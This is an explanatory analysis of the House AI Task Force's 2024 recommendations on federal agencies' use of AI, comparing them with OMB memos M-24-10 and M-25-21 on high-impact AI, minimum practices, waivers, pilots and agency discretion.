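# The House AI Task Force's recommendation on rules for federal agencies' own use of AI

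## What the Task Force recommended for agencies' use of AI

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in the US House of Representatives who spent most of 2024 considering what Congress should do about AI. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced it in February 2024, and each appointed half of its members. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. Johnson and Jeffries received its report on 17 December 2024, according to a release from Jeffries's office, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024).

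The report's opening chapter, "Government Use", covers the AI that federal agencies buy, build and run, while most of the 15 chapters cover AI in the country at large, from intellectual property to farming. Agencies' use of AI was already common. Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) note in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* that the Task Force cited a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, in which 20 of 23 agencies reported using AI.

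The detailed rules for agencies' use of AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memos direct how agencies manage information technology. On 28 March 2024, OMB issued a memo numbered M-24-10 and titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It relied on two statutes and Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked that order on returning to office, and in January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14179, directing OMB to revise the memo. On 3 April 2025, OMB rescinded M-24-10 and replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

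The Task Force published its report between the two memos, while M-24-10 was in force. Neither memo is therefore a response to its advice, so comparing them with the report can show only how closely each matches what the members wanted.

### The standing of the report

The Task Force could only advise. Its members consulted the House committees with jurisdiction over the various subjects, but those committees remained responsible for writing legislation. Kudrin and colleagues note that the Task Force's own work ended when it delivered the report. Lieu called the document "only the first step".

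The report is also deliberately unspecific about legislation. The law firm DLA Piper noted in *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) that the members endorsed no particular bill. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the Task Force, told reporters that earlier drafts had been "more restrictive in singling out individual pieces of legislation", and that the final recommendations mostly flag matters Congress may want to take up, according to FedScoop's *House AI task force releases final report*. Each recommendation is therefore a short direction to lawmakers, without the definitions, thresholds and deadlines that a statute or an OMB memo would need, and readers probably shouldn't put much weight on any single word.

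Sources disagree on how many recommendations the Task Force made. Kudrin and colleagues count 85 and DLA Piper counts 89, while a copy of the report with a provisional cover gives both figures. The difference does not affect the Government Use chapter.

The members adopted seven principles for the whole report, which the engineering society ASME lists in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Report*. They include "Empower Government with AI", "Protect Against AI Risks and Harms" and "Keep Humans at the Center of AI Policy". The Government Use chapter reflects all three.

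### What makes an OMB memo binding

An OMB memo is an instruction from the president's budget office that agency heads must follow, but it is not a statute and does not regulate the public. *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which OMB published alongside M-24-10, describes the public comments on the draft memo and is the clearest statement of where OMB thinks its power comes from. One commenter had doubted that OMB could lawfully order an agency to stop using AI that broke the memo's risk rules. OMB answered that two recent statutes supported the order and complemented its "longstanding authority to establish binding government-wide policies" on information technology.

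Congress passed the older of those statutes, the *AI in Government Act of 2020*, in December 2020. Its section 104, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Guidance for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), gave OMB's director 270 days to send the head of each agency a memorandum that would "inform the development of policies" on acquiring and using AI. Congress also required periodic updates to the memorandum and required agencies to publish their plans for complying. The deadline passed in September 2021. OMB issued M-24-10 about two and a half years later, after Biden's executive order required such guidance.

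The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defense bill, listed material that OMB must consider when it writes the guidance and required OMB to develop ways to protect privacy and government data. It also required agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses. The Act exempts the intelligence agencies, and its inventory requirement does not apply to the Department of Defense. M-24-10 also did not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, because Biden's order excluded it.

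These two statutes require OMB to have some guidance on agency AI, whoever is president. A new administration can rewrite the memo, as Trump's did, but only Congress can remove that requirement. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, made this point about the chapter within days of its release. In a statement collected in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024), she wrote that Congress had since 2020 required OMB to issue "binding guidance that ultimately became Memo M-24-10", and that the incoming administration should remember that Congress had "demanded principled rules & transparency".

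She is right about the continuity, though "binding" needs a qualification. The words quoted above from section 104 are about informing policies, and OMB cited the 2022 Act and its own general powers, along with that section, as the basis for the power to halt a non-compliant system. Congress clearly required guidance, but OMB chose how much force to give it. That choice has decent legal support, though OMB could make a different one.

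Enforcement is weaker than the word "binding" suggests. Some commenters wanted OMB to make an agency's budget depend on compliance. OMB replied that it had several ways to oversee agencies and saw no need to commit to budgetary consequences in advance, especially as the statutes did not specify them.

### Core principles, and controls that match the system

The Task Force complained that rules on agencies' use of AI were scattered across statutes, executive orders and OMB memos, with no "single source of comprehensive guidance" on responsible use. In its first key finding, it responded that all agencies' AI policies should follow the same core principles, with flexibility for each agency to adapt them to its own mission. Under the same finding, the controls on a system should match its complexity and risk, and none of this should conflict with existing law.

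The idea of common principles predates the Task Force. In December 2020, during Trump's first term, Executive Order 13960 directed agencies to follow "the common set of Principles" it set out for government AI, under policy guidance from OMB (Federal Register, 2020). By 2024, presidents from both parties had supported the idea. It is harder to decide how much an agency must do for a particular system. The Task Force gave the example of a simple tool that automates steps in a workflow, which does not need the same controls as a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) with access to sensitive data.

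The reasoning is presumably that some tools need closer review than others. A program that forwards completed forms to the right desk can go wrong in only a few ways, and someone will notice when it does. A language model that reads case files could disclose their contents or state something false in fluent prose, and no one can test every request that staff might type into it. If both tools must pass the same assessment, the agency either wastes effort on the first or examines the second too lightly.

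The example separates the two tools by how complicated they are and what data they can reach, but it leaves out what the agency does with their output. A short scoring formula that picks which benefit claimants to investigate is simple software and may touch little sensitive data, yet a mistake in it could cost someone a month's income. The general word "risk" in the finding still covers that case. In both memos, OMB instead attached extra duties to uses of AI that have serious consequences for people, however simple the software.

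In the Advancing American AI Act, Congress had already excluded any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded" from the definition of an AI system, giving word processors and map navigation as examples. This exclusion is also a way to keep rules proportionate, but it is crude and has become dated, because an ordinary word processor can now include a capable language model.

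### Building on existing law

In the first of two recommendations that develop the finding, the Task Force advised an "information and systems-level approach" to AI in government. An AI model usually reaches an agency as part of an information system, and federal law already governs the security of such systems, the personal data in them and how agencies buy them. The Task Force advised lawmakers to start from those laws to avoid what FedScoop summarizes as inefficiency, confusion and competing requirements. The laws are largely in chapter 35 of title 44 of the US Code, which covers federal information policy. A House committee had chosen the same chapter for a 2024 bill, the Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act, which *House Report 118-905* sets out as a new subchapter.

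A system-level approach suggests that an agency can clear a piece of software once and then use it. Vendors and others had pressed OMB for something close to this in their comments on the draft of M-24-10. They wanted a "do once, use many" process, in which a vendor would fill in one form that every agency accepted, and some wanted OMB to fold its AI rules into FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services for security. OMB resisted the FedRAMP idea, arguing that security controls apply broadly, whereas the risk of AI depends on what an agency uses it for. Its example was software that summarizes text, which would need considerably different assessment and testing in different settings.

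Security and privacy questions about a product are much the same at every agency, so having twenty agencies answer them separately is wasteful. But an earlier approval for summarizing meeting notes can't establish whether the product's summaries are good enough to inform an asylum decision. The Task Force did not say which questions a shared clearance should settle and which each agency should assess for itself.

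The other recommendation is to support flexible governance. The Task Force warned against overlapping requirements and undue burdens on agencies. The members accepted that following rules takes effort, but they objected to effort that adds no protection, such as a second assessment that repeats an earlier one under another name. OMB had heard the same concern a year earlier, and in the final M-24-10 it promised to share templates, sample documents and lessons on testing through a council of the agencies' Chief AI Officers, the officials who oversee compliance.

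In a third recommendation in the chapter, the Task Force urged the government to "reduce administrative burdens and bureaucracy using AI". The members wanted agencies to use AI to cut paperwork and delay. Their remarks on old computer systems, whose upkeep takes 80 percent of federal spending on information technology, were in the same spirit. The recommendation supports the case for adopting AI, but it doesn't call for fewer rules on AI and has no bearing on how strict an OMB memo should be.

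### The safeguards in the same chapter

The Task Force wanted to give agencies flexibility and avoid undue burden, but it also asked for protections, one of them quite demanding. It called for a rule that every agency's AI policy must contain "plain language notification and appeals processes" for people and organizations affected by a government determination that AI has "substantively and meaningfully augmented", as quoted by FedScoop. It wanted appeals to include independent human review.

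The Task Force may have gone further than OMB on notice. Its notice would apply when AI meaningfully augments a decision, which can happen even if an official decides mainly on other grounds. In both memos, OMB reserved its extra duties for cases in which the AI output is a principal basis for the decision, which sounds like a narrower class. The Task Force also leaned towards a uniform notice requirement, which OMB had rejected. OMB had called a "one-size-fits-all notice requirement" impractical because government decisions vary so much.

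The members added a general caution about what they called "algorithm-informed" decision-making, a phrase that DLA Piper highlights. They were milder on disclosure. The chapter lists things agencies might disclose but does not require them to publish everything on the list, and where data are private or secret, agencies have the option of describing how they collected them. Kudrin and colleagues therefore overstate the recommendation when they write that the report advocates "required" disclosure by agencies of their data, software, model development and uses. The rest of the chapter makes OMB responsible for setting policy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology for technical support, and discusses cybersecurity and the hiring of people who understand AI at some length.

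The chapter describes the Biden administration's memo, M-24-10, but does not evaluate it. The Task Force gave lawmakers a general warning about undue burden and never called the memo too burdensome, so reading the warning as criticism or approval of the memo is an inference. The members also had little evidence to judge the memo by, since the deadline for agencies to apply its main safeguards was 1 December 2024, sixteen days before the report came out.

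Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican on the Task Force, had told FedScoop some weeks earlier that the Biden administration's approach to AI was "more heavy-handed than I would have liked to have seen". Obernolte confirmed that members had met Trump's transition team and were discussing what might happen to Biden's executive order. Cammack was speaking of AI policy in general, though, and the text that she and 23 colleagues put their names to does not repeat her criticism.

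### Four tests for a memo

The Task Force's advice can be summarized as four tests: consistency, flexibility, proportion to risk, and fit with existing law. This grouping is editorial, as the Task Force did not list them this way.

Consistency means that agencies work from the same principles and definitions, so that two agencies using the same tool for the same purpose reach the same answer unless their missions give them a reason to differ. Flexibility means that agencies may differ when they have such a reason. OMB supported flexibility by noting that M-24-10 applied to agencies of very different size, mission, budget and expertise. The two tests conflict, and the conflict is manageable only if an agency that departs from the common rule records why, because outsiders otherwise cannot tell whether the agency adapted the rule or neglected it.

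A memo can fail the test of proportion by imposing too many requirements on harmless tools, the problem the Task Force's workflow example suggests, or too few on consequential systems. This test also covers the chapter's safeguards. A memo that dropped notice and appeal for people harmed by an AI-assisted decision would be less burdensome, but it would still fall short of what the members asked for.

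It is easier to keep AI rules from contradicting existing law than from duplicating it. OMB explained that the practices in M-24-10 supplement other legal duties and do not replace them, and it stated in M-25-21 that the memo "does not supersede" more general federal policies. Such statements prevent conflicts between rules but not duplication. An agency that must complete a privacy review under one law and an AI assessment under the memo still has to write two documents, perhaps answering the same questions in both, unless OMB lets one count towards the other.

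## Which AI uses carry extra duties, and what the duties are

Under both OMB memos, M-24-10 and its replacement, M-25-21, an agency applies the minimum practices (required safeguards such as testing and impact assessment) to only some of its AI. Whether it must do so depends on whether the software counts as AI, whether its output is a principal basis for a decision, and how seriously that decision affects people's rights or safety. OMB kept this way of sorting uses in M-25-21 but made much larger changes to the duties.

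### What counts as AI

Both memos use a definition of AI that Congress wrote into the defense authorization act for 2019. It covers several kinds of systems, including those that learn from data. In M-24-10, OMB added notes on how to read the definition, then repeated them almost word for word in M-25-21. One note excludes any system "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", including robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed steps such as copying entries from one form to another. Another bars agencies from leaving a system out because it is technically simple.

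The simple workflow tool in the Task Force's example would therefore usually fall outside both memos, so OMB had dealt with that case nine months before the Task Force raised it. However, a formula that scores benefit claimants probably counts as AI if a statistician fitted its weights to past cases, but not if an official picked them by hand, even though a mistake would do the same harm. Commenters on the draft of M-24-10 had asked OMB to cover automated decision-making systems explicitly. OMB declined because such systems do not always use AI.

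### From two categories to one

In M-24-10, OMB attached extra duties to two categories of AI. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organization that had a "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. AI was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Some uses, such as medical diagnosis, fell into both categories.

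In M-25-21, OMB merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI, and roughly combined their definitions. The new definition leaves out the environment. It also drops the condition that a rights decision must concern a specific person. If anything, this widens the category, since closing a benefits office affects access to services but isn't a decision about a specific person. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the single category as a way to track uses that need "heightened due diligence". An agency now makes one determination, which a commentator in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* expected to be "significantly easier".

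The merger also changed which duties apply to which AI. In M-24-10, OMB had reserved several duties, including those on discrimination and appeals, for rights-impacting AI, so an agency whose software only controlled a dam did not owe them. All the practices in M-25-21 apply to all high-impact AI. A right of appeal means little for a dam, so OMB added "when appropriate" to that requirement.

Each memo also lists purposes for which OMB presumes that an AI use belongs in the category unless the agency finds otherwise. M-24-10 had 28 entries and M-25-21 has 15, though much of the reduction comes from combining entries. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (Brookings, 2025) noted that OMB had removed purposes concerning elections and the copying of a person's likeness without consent. The newer list also omits detecting emotions, monitoring students and advising on child custody.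 Neither list is exhaustive, so an agency that used AI to advise on custody would still have to check that use against the definition, but it would no longer start by presuming that the duties apply.

OMB also changed the wording of the presumption, which may matter more than the shorter list. In M-24-10, the presumption applied when AI would "control or significantly influence" a listed outcome. In M-25-21, it applies when AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in a listed area. In 2024, a tool that strongly influenced a decision without being a principal basis for it was presumed to be covered unless the agency showed otherwise. On a literal reading of the 2025 text, such a tool is no longer presumed to be covered.

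### How much influence makes a principal basis

Neither memo defines "principal basis", but the wording "a principal basis" allows for more than one. OMB explained in M-25-21 that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, but also that AI can be part of a process in a listed area without being a principal basis for the result. This makes it hard to classify uses in which software recommends a decision and an official signs it.

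*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) gives a detailed reading of "principal basis." Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, wrote the guidance in consultation with OMB, but it is not an official OMB determination. He calls the test "functional, not formal," meaning that an agency should ask what actually justified the decision in the documented workflow. Suppose software summarizes an applicant's file against the job's requirements. The summary is not a principal basis if an official then reviews the underlying documents and would reach the same result from them. If officials in practice just approve what the software produced, the summary is a principal basis and the minimum practices apply.

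By this reasoning, résumé screening is typically not high-impact, even though pre-employment screening is on OMB's list. OPM wanted agencies to reach that result more often. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a blog post published with the guidance, OPM complained that other agencies had been "overly cautious" about the standard. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected, in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), that a tool "can have a really significant impact on an outcome" and still not count as high-impact. He added that a number of agencies had already reasoned in their inventories that a tool is not high-impact if it does not directly make the decision.

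Kupor's test is stricter than that shortcut, because a human signature does not settle the matter. Its practical weakness is that it depends on officials going back to the record, when agencies usually buy summarizers to save them from reading it. People also tend to trust automated suggestions too readily. OMB defined this tendency, automation bias, in M-24-10 and required operator training to address it, but M-25-21 does not use the term.

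The test also does little to ensure consistency. Two agencies could use the same résumé tool in the same way and classify it differently because staff at one keep better notes. The Federation of American Scientists, which compared the two memos' thresholds, warned of "fragmented governance" and uneven protection for the people most affected. Both are likely when the test is undefined and each agency applies it to itself.

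### The duties side by side

Under M-24-10, an agency had to follow fifteen practices for a rights-impacting use, nine of which also applied to safety-impacting uses. M-25-21 has seven. The requirements changed less than their number did, because OMB folded some of the old practices into others.

| Duty | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | In conditions close to real use | Reflecting expected real-world outcomes, with plans to reduce risks |
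| Impact assessment | Purpose, risks, data quality; benefits weighed against risks | Purpose, data, impacts, costs; signed risk acceptance |
| Independent review | A separate practice | Part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least yearly | Ongoing, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Operator training | Yes, including on automation bias | Yes |
| Human oversight | Yes, with a fail-safe where no one can step in at once | Yes, with a fail-safe when practicable |
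| Appeals | Rights-impacting only, where practicable | All high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Consultation | Rights-impacting only: affected communities | An option for users and the public to send feedback, where appropriate |
| Discrimination | Rights-impacting only: tests for disparities between groups | No separate practice |
| Public notice | Plain-language inventory entry, and notice to people using the service | No separate practice |
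| Notice of an adverse decision | Rights-impacting only | None |
| Opt-out to a human | Rights-impacting only, where practicable | Pilots only, when possible |

OMB's memos build on existing legal requirements in some places but not others. Under M-25-21, the AI impact assessment should refer to any relevant privacy impact assessment, which spares staff some repetition, and both memos let agencies extend an existing appeals process to cover AI. On security, M-24-10 was arguably closer to the Task Force's system-level approach, because it required agencies to build the independent evaluation into an existing release or oversight process, such as the Authorization to Operate, the security approval for a government information system. M-25-21 treats accepting AI risk as separate from that approval, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance that accountability for AI would "mirror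 the existing process for using government IT".

### Weighing the risk and signing for it

In M-24-10, OMB told agencies that they "should not use the AI" if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks. "Should" is weaker than the "must" that OMB used for most of the practices, but OMB also required the independent evaluation to ensure that expected benefits outweighed potential risks.

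M-25-21 contains no such comparison. The agency sets out the expected benefits, costs and potential impacts. An internal reviewer who did not help develop the system adds any concerns, and an official signs to accept the risk. OMB still requires agencies to stop using the AI if they cannot properly mitigate its risks.

The 2024 rule set a standard, but an office that badly wanted a tool could meet it by describing the benefits generously. The 2025 rule requires a named official to sign for the decision. That is a real gain, close to what some commenters had sought in 2024, when OMB refused to make agencies name the individuals responsible for decisions under their compliance plans. But the 2025 rule has no such standard, so an official who signs for a poor trade-off has still complied. OMB could have asked for both a standard and a named official with little extra burden.

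### Notice, appeals and discrimination

M-24-10 required notice at two points. Agencies had to give "reasonable and timely notice" of covered AI to people who dealt with a service that relied on it and were likely to be affected. If rights-impacting AI then led to an adverse decision about someone, the agency had to notify that person and provide a way to contact it and information on any right to appeal. M-25-21 has neither duty and mentions notice to individuals only in its conditions for pilots. Agencies still publish their inventories, so a researcher can learn that a system exists, but the person it affected may never hear of it.

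M-25-21 keeps the appeal requirement from M-24-10, the 2024 memo, with about the same degree of qualification. Agencies must give people affected by AI-enabled decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". M-25-21 drops the 2024 requirement that agencies create another form of human oversight when they could not offer an appeal. The Task Force wanted the person who hears the appeal to be independent, but neither memo requires this.

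OMB softened the duties on discrimination more than the table shows. Under M-24-10, an agency had to measure whether a rights-impacting system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and stop using the system for decisions if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. Under M-25-21, an agency must describe any data on legally protected classes, plan to mitigate expected harms such as unlawful discrimination, and monitor for breaches of civil rights law. The newer memo still covers unlawful discrimination, but it no longer requires agencies to measure differences in performance between demographic groups, which is the measurement most likely to reveal such discrimination.

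M-25-21 moved away from the Task Force on notice, whether or not it moved towards it on lighter rules. The Task Force asked for notification and appeals together, and someone who does not know that software contributed to a decision is unlikely to challenge the software. Omitting notice might avoid duplication, since due process and other law may already require an agency to explain itself, but a letter denying a claim need not mention AI unless some other rule requires it. Brookings stressed the continuity between the memos, which is fair for testing, assessment and monitoring, but its comparison doesn't mention the loss of notice.

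The Task Force objected to effort that adds no protection. Combining three overlapping monitoring practices into one addresses that objection. Dropping the disparity tests also saves effort, but it removes a protection, and the Task Force did not recommend that.

### What OMB told its critics in 2024

OMB received 208 written comments on its draft of M-24-10. Some commenters said the definitions were so broad that they would cover innocuous uses. OMB responded by removing some presumed uses, adding others and adjusting the wording. Other commenters argued that no one could exhaustively document the training data of a very large model, and that trying might expose trade secrets. OMB answered that "sufficient descriptive information" would be enough, but it kept the duty to document the data because flawed training data affects how a system performs.

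The draft of M-24-10, which the White House released in November 2023, would have required agencies to notify people, where practicable, whenever AI "meaningfully influences the outcome of decisions" about them. That is closer to what the Task Force later requested than anything in either final memo. In the final M-24-10, OMB narrowed the notice requirement to adverse decisions but made it firmer by removing "where practicable". OMB also exempted tools used solely against fraud from the opt-out.

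Commenters who found the draft too weak wanted OMB to ban some uses outright, including predictive policing and emotion recognition. OMB refused, partly because agencies already had to avoid AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. That reason was reasonable in 2024 but no longer holds, because OMB has since dropped the requirement.

OMB also rejected a scale of high, limited and low risk like the one in the European Union's AI Act, calling its own method more streamlined. The method is simpler, but a small difference between two uses can determine whether all of the practices apply or none do, so agencies have good reason to argue about the category's boundary. In M-25-21, OMB reminded agencies that risk management should be proportionate to the anticipated risk, which lets them vary how thoroughly they carry out each practice but not which practices they follow.

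### A constructed example: flagging benefit fraud

A hypothetical federal agency pays 100,000 benefit claims a month. It buys software trained on past investigations, and the software flags 1,000 claims as possible fraud. The agency holds those payments until an investigator has reviewed them. Investigators confirm fraud in 300 cases. The other 700 claimants are honest but have to wait for their money.

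The software counts as AI under M-24-10 because it learned from data. OMB's list of rights-impacting purposes includes detecting fraudulent use of government services, so the tool is presumed to be rights-impacting. The agency would struggle to rebut that presumption, because the flag alone triggers the hold. The agency must then assess the data, which may overrepresent groups that investigators targeted in the past, and test the tool in realistic conditions. It must also check whether honest claimants from some groups are more likely to face a hold, and weigh the money saved against 700 delayed payments. It need not consult the people under investigation, but it should consider consulting outside experts or groups that represent claimants. It must provide human review where practicable and tell people about the adverse action, although it may delay this notice during an active law enforcement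 investigation. It need not offer an opt-out, because the tool is used only to detect fraud.

The tool gets the same classification under M-25-21 because OMB kept fraud detection on its list. The agency must still test the tool, assess its impact, monitor it, train the investigators, oversee the results, hear appeals and accept feedback. An official signs to accept the risk that honest people will wait. But the memo does not require the agency to tell the 700 that software flagged them, or to compare error rates between groups. Neither M-25-21 nor the earlier M-24-10 requires an opt-out in this case.

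The agency might instead stop holding payments and have an investigator examine each flagged file before anything happens to the claimant. If Kupor's reasoning were applied to benefits, the investigator's own review could justify a later decision to stop payment. The flag would not be a principal basis for that decision, though it would still be the reason for opening the file. Neither memo makes clear whether an investigation in itself has a "significant effect" on someone's privacy, and the classification could depend on that.

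The minimum practices do not apply to a language model that summarizes internal policy documents for staff. It is AI under both memos, but it appears on neither list and is not used to make decisions about people. If it is a widely used commercial product, the agency may not have to describe it individually, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) provides for consolidated reporting of certain such products.

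That is true even if the documents are sensitive, though the Task Force wanted stronger controls in that case. In both memos, OMB excluded the privacy and security of data that goes into a model from what it calls risks from the use of AI, and left them to existing law. The duties can apply when staff use the same product for something else, such as reviewing applications for veterans' benefits.

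## Who decides, and how an agency can depart from the rules

Each agency decides which of its AI uses fall under the minimum practices, so consistency across the government depends heavily on who makes that decision and who else learns of it. OMB kept most of M-24-10's offices and paperwork in M-25-21. It made larger changes to how an agency can excuse an AI use from the practices, mostly by letting more junior officials decide and by reducing its own role.

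### What keeps agencies aligned

Both memos require every agency to have a Chief AI Officer, and Brookings reports that at least 57 agencies had appointed one by July 2024. In M-25-21, OMB kept the officer's main tasks of advising the agency head, maintaining the use case inventory and overseeing compliance. At the largest agencies, the officer must still hold a senior executive post or its equivalent. For other agencies, OMB lowered the minimum civil service grade from 15 to 14. It also dropped a requirement that AI, rather than data or information technology in general, be a primary part of the officer's job at a large agency. That makes it easier to give the title to an already busy chief information officer.

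Large agencies must also convene an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. M-24-10 required these boards to meet at least twice a year, but M-25-21 sets no frequency. Officials responsible for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties still have seats, but those responsible for equity no longer do. A government-wide council of Chief AI Officers, chaired by OMB, develops shared templates and circulates good examples. It expires in April 2030 unless OMB's director extends it.

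OMB kept the two public documents that Congress requires: a compliance plan every two years until 2036 and a use case inventory every year. It dropped a requirement to release aggregate figures on uses that agencies do not list individually, such as those of the Department of Defense. Common templates help outsiders compare agencies, but an agency only has to send OMB its plan and does not have to wait for approval.

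Agencies may also adapt the rules. Both memos encourage them to keep their own AI principles, provided these do not conflict with OMB's, and to develop extra practices. M-24-10 also required agencies to identify and address risks specific to their own uses. By 2025, OMB was more concerned that agencies might add too much. M-25-21 only encourages them to identify and address such risks, and it tells them to write policies with the "minimum number of requirements necessary" for trustworthy use.

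### Ways out of the minimum practices

| Route | Who decides | What the agency needs | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determination, M-24-10 | Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate | Documented risk assessment | OMB within 30 days; the public, through a summary |
| Determination, M-25-21 | An "appropriate agency official" | Written documentation | Chief AI Officer; OMB on request; the public, through a summary |
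| Waiver, both memos | Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate | Risk assessment showing one of two grounds | OMB within 30 days; the public, through a summary |
| Extension, M-24-10 only | OMB | Detailed justification and a plan to comply | No separate public notice |
| Pilot, M-25-21 only | Chief AI Officer | Four conditions, two of them qualified | No separate report to OMB or the public |

A determination is a written finding that a use on OMB's list of presumed purposes does not meet the definition. Under M-24-10, the Chief AI Officer had to base it on a risk assessment of the specific system in its context and send OMB the supporting evidence. Under M-25-21, another official can make the finding and notify the Chief AI Officer, who can reverse it at any time, and OMB no longer specifies a risk assessment.

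M-25-21 is also inconsistent about reporting. Under its main text, the Chief AI Officer provides determinations to OMB "upon request", but a table of actions at the end lists a duty to report determinations and waivers directly to OMB every year, and 30 days after significant modifications. OMB probably intended the "upon request" wording to apply to determinations, because the table refers to a paragraph that covers only waivers, but two agencies could still follow the same memo and report differently.

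With a waiver, the agency accepts that its AI falls in the category but excuses it from one or more of the practices. Both memos allow this if following the practice would, on balance, increase the risk to people's safety or rights, or if it would unacceptably hamper the agency's critical work. The Chief AI Officer must certify every year that each waiver is still valid, but neither memo sets an end date for waivers.

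OMB changed waivers less than any other route for departing from the rules, but commentators have repeatedly overstated the change. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, calls the 2025 standard broader and more permissive. Brookings describes public disclosure of waivers as new, although M-24-10 already required a published summary of each one. The law firm Hunton lists the waivers themselves among the key differences.

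Only M-24-10 allowed extensions. It gave agencies about eight months, until 1 December 2024, to apply the practices or stop using the AI. An agency that could not meet the deadline for a particular use could ask OMB, by 15 October 2024, for up to one more year. It had to explain how it was limiting the risks in the meantime, and OMB ruled out renewals. An extension was the only departure from the rules in either memo that needed approval from outside the agency.

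M-25-21 allows no extensions, but it set a new deadline. Agencies had 365 days from 3 April 2025, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had implemented the practices. (Brookings gives 15 April because it misdated the memo.) An agency with the longest possible extension under M-24-10 would have had to comply by 1 December 2025, four months before the new deadline for all agencies. The older practices had been in force for only four months when OMB rescinded them.

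### Pilots

M-24-10 encouraged agencies to use pilots as a last stage of testing, with strong safeguards, but its exemption for testing generally did not cover tests in real-world conditions. In M-25-21, OMB exempted pilots on four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the Chief AI Officer must certify it and track it centrally. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must also apply the minimum practices "where practicable".

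OMB did not define "limited". Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency from the fraud example tries its software for six months in one region that handles 10,000 claims a month. If the software performs there as it did nationally, it will flag 100 claims a month, 70 of them from honest people, so 420 honest people will wait for their money over the whole pilot. The agency could argue that letting suspected fraudsters opt out would defeat the purpose, and that a full impact assessment is impracticable before it has any results to assess.

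There is still a good reason to exempt pilots. The agency learns its error rate from 420 delayed payments, whereas a national launch would delay 700 every month, and an agency that had to complete every practice before a small trial might never run one. But the public record of pilots is weak. Outsiders can judge determinations and waivers from the published summaries, but M-25-21 doesn't require a summary for a pilot, or a finding that its risk is acceptable. A maximum length and a short public notice would have been little burden on agencies.

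### The dispute over discretion

M-25-21 also directs agency heads to let trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risks of AI uses. OMB encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the mission outcome of the use. OMB presumably expects these officials to decide faster and understand the work better than more senior ones. For example, a hospital manager at the Department of Veterans Affairs may understand the consequences of a missed diagnosis better than a Chief AI Officer in Washington.

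Langevin accepts that agencies need room to judge risks in their own settings, since faults in a clinical tool do different harm from faults in a benefits system. But she objects that OMB has also left agencies to design their own procedures, and that the quality of those procedures will depend more on an agency's staff and money than on the needs of its mission. The agencies that struggle may include those whose tools matter most to poor or marginalized people. Some Chief AI Officers are career officials with dedicated staff, while others hold the post in an acting capacity or alongside unrelated work.

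The four compliance plans she compared support her argument. The General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the government, sends waiver requests to both its Chief AI Officer and a board of senior leaders, and a dedicated safety team reviews potential high-impact uses. The Department of Labor has an impact assessment framework but no set waiver process beyond it. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body, was still writing its waiver policy, although algorithms are especially contentious in its field. Four plans are a small sample, and they describe only what agencies intend to do, so they are evidence that procedures are uneven but don't yet show whether any harm is.

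*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security directive, in effect since September 2026, that lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on particular uses. One ban covers improper large-scale surveillance of individuals. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the officer could lift this ban without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without notifying Congress or the public, and without setting an expiry date.

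The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thinks a capable officer could argue around this. The condition does somewhat limit waivers of OMB's minimum practices, which would still need one of OMB's two grounds, a report to OMB and a public summary. Bowman's criticism is strongest for bans that the department adopted for itself, because M-25-21 contains no list of banned uses and OMB's conditions therefore do not protect those bans.

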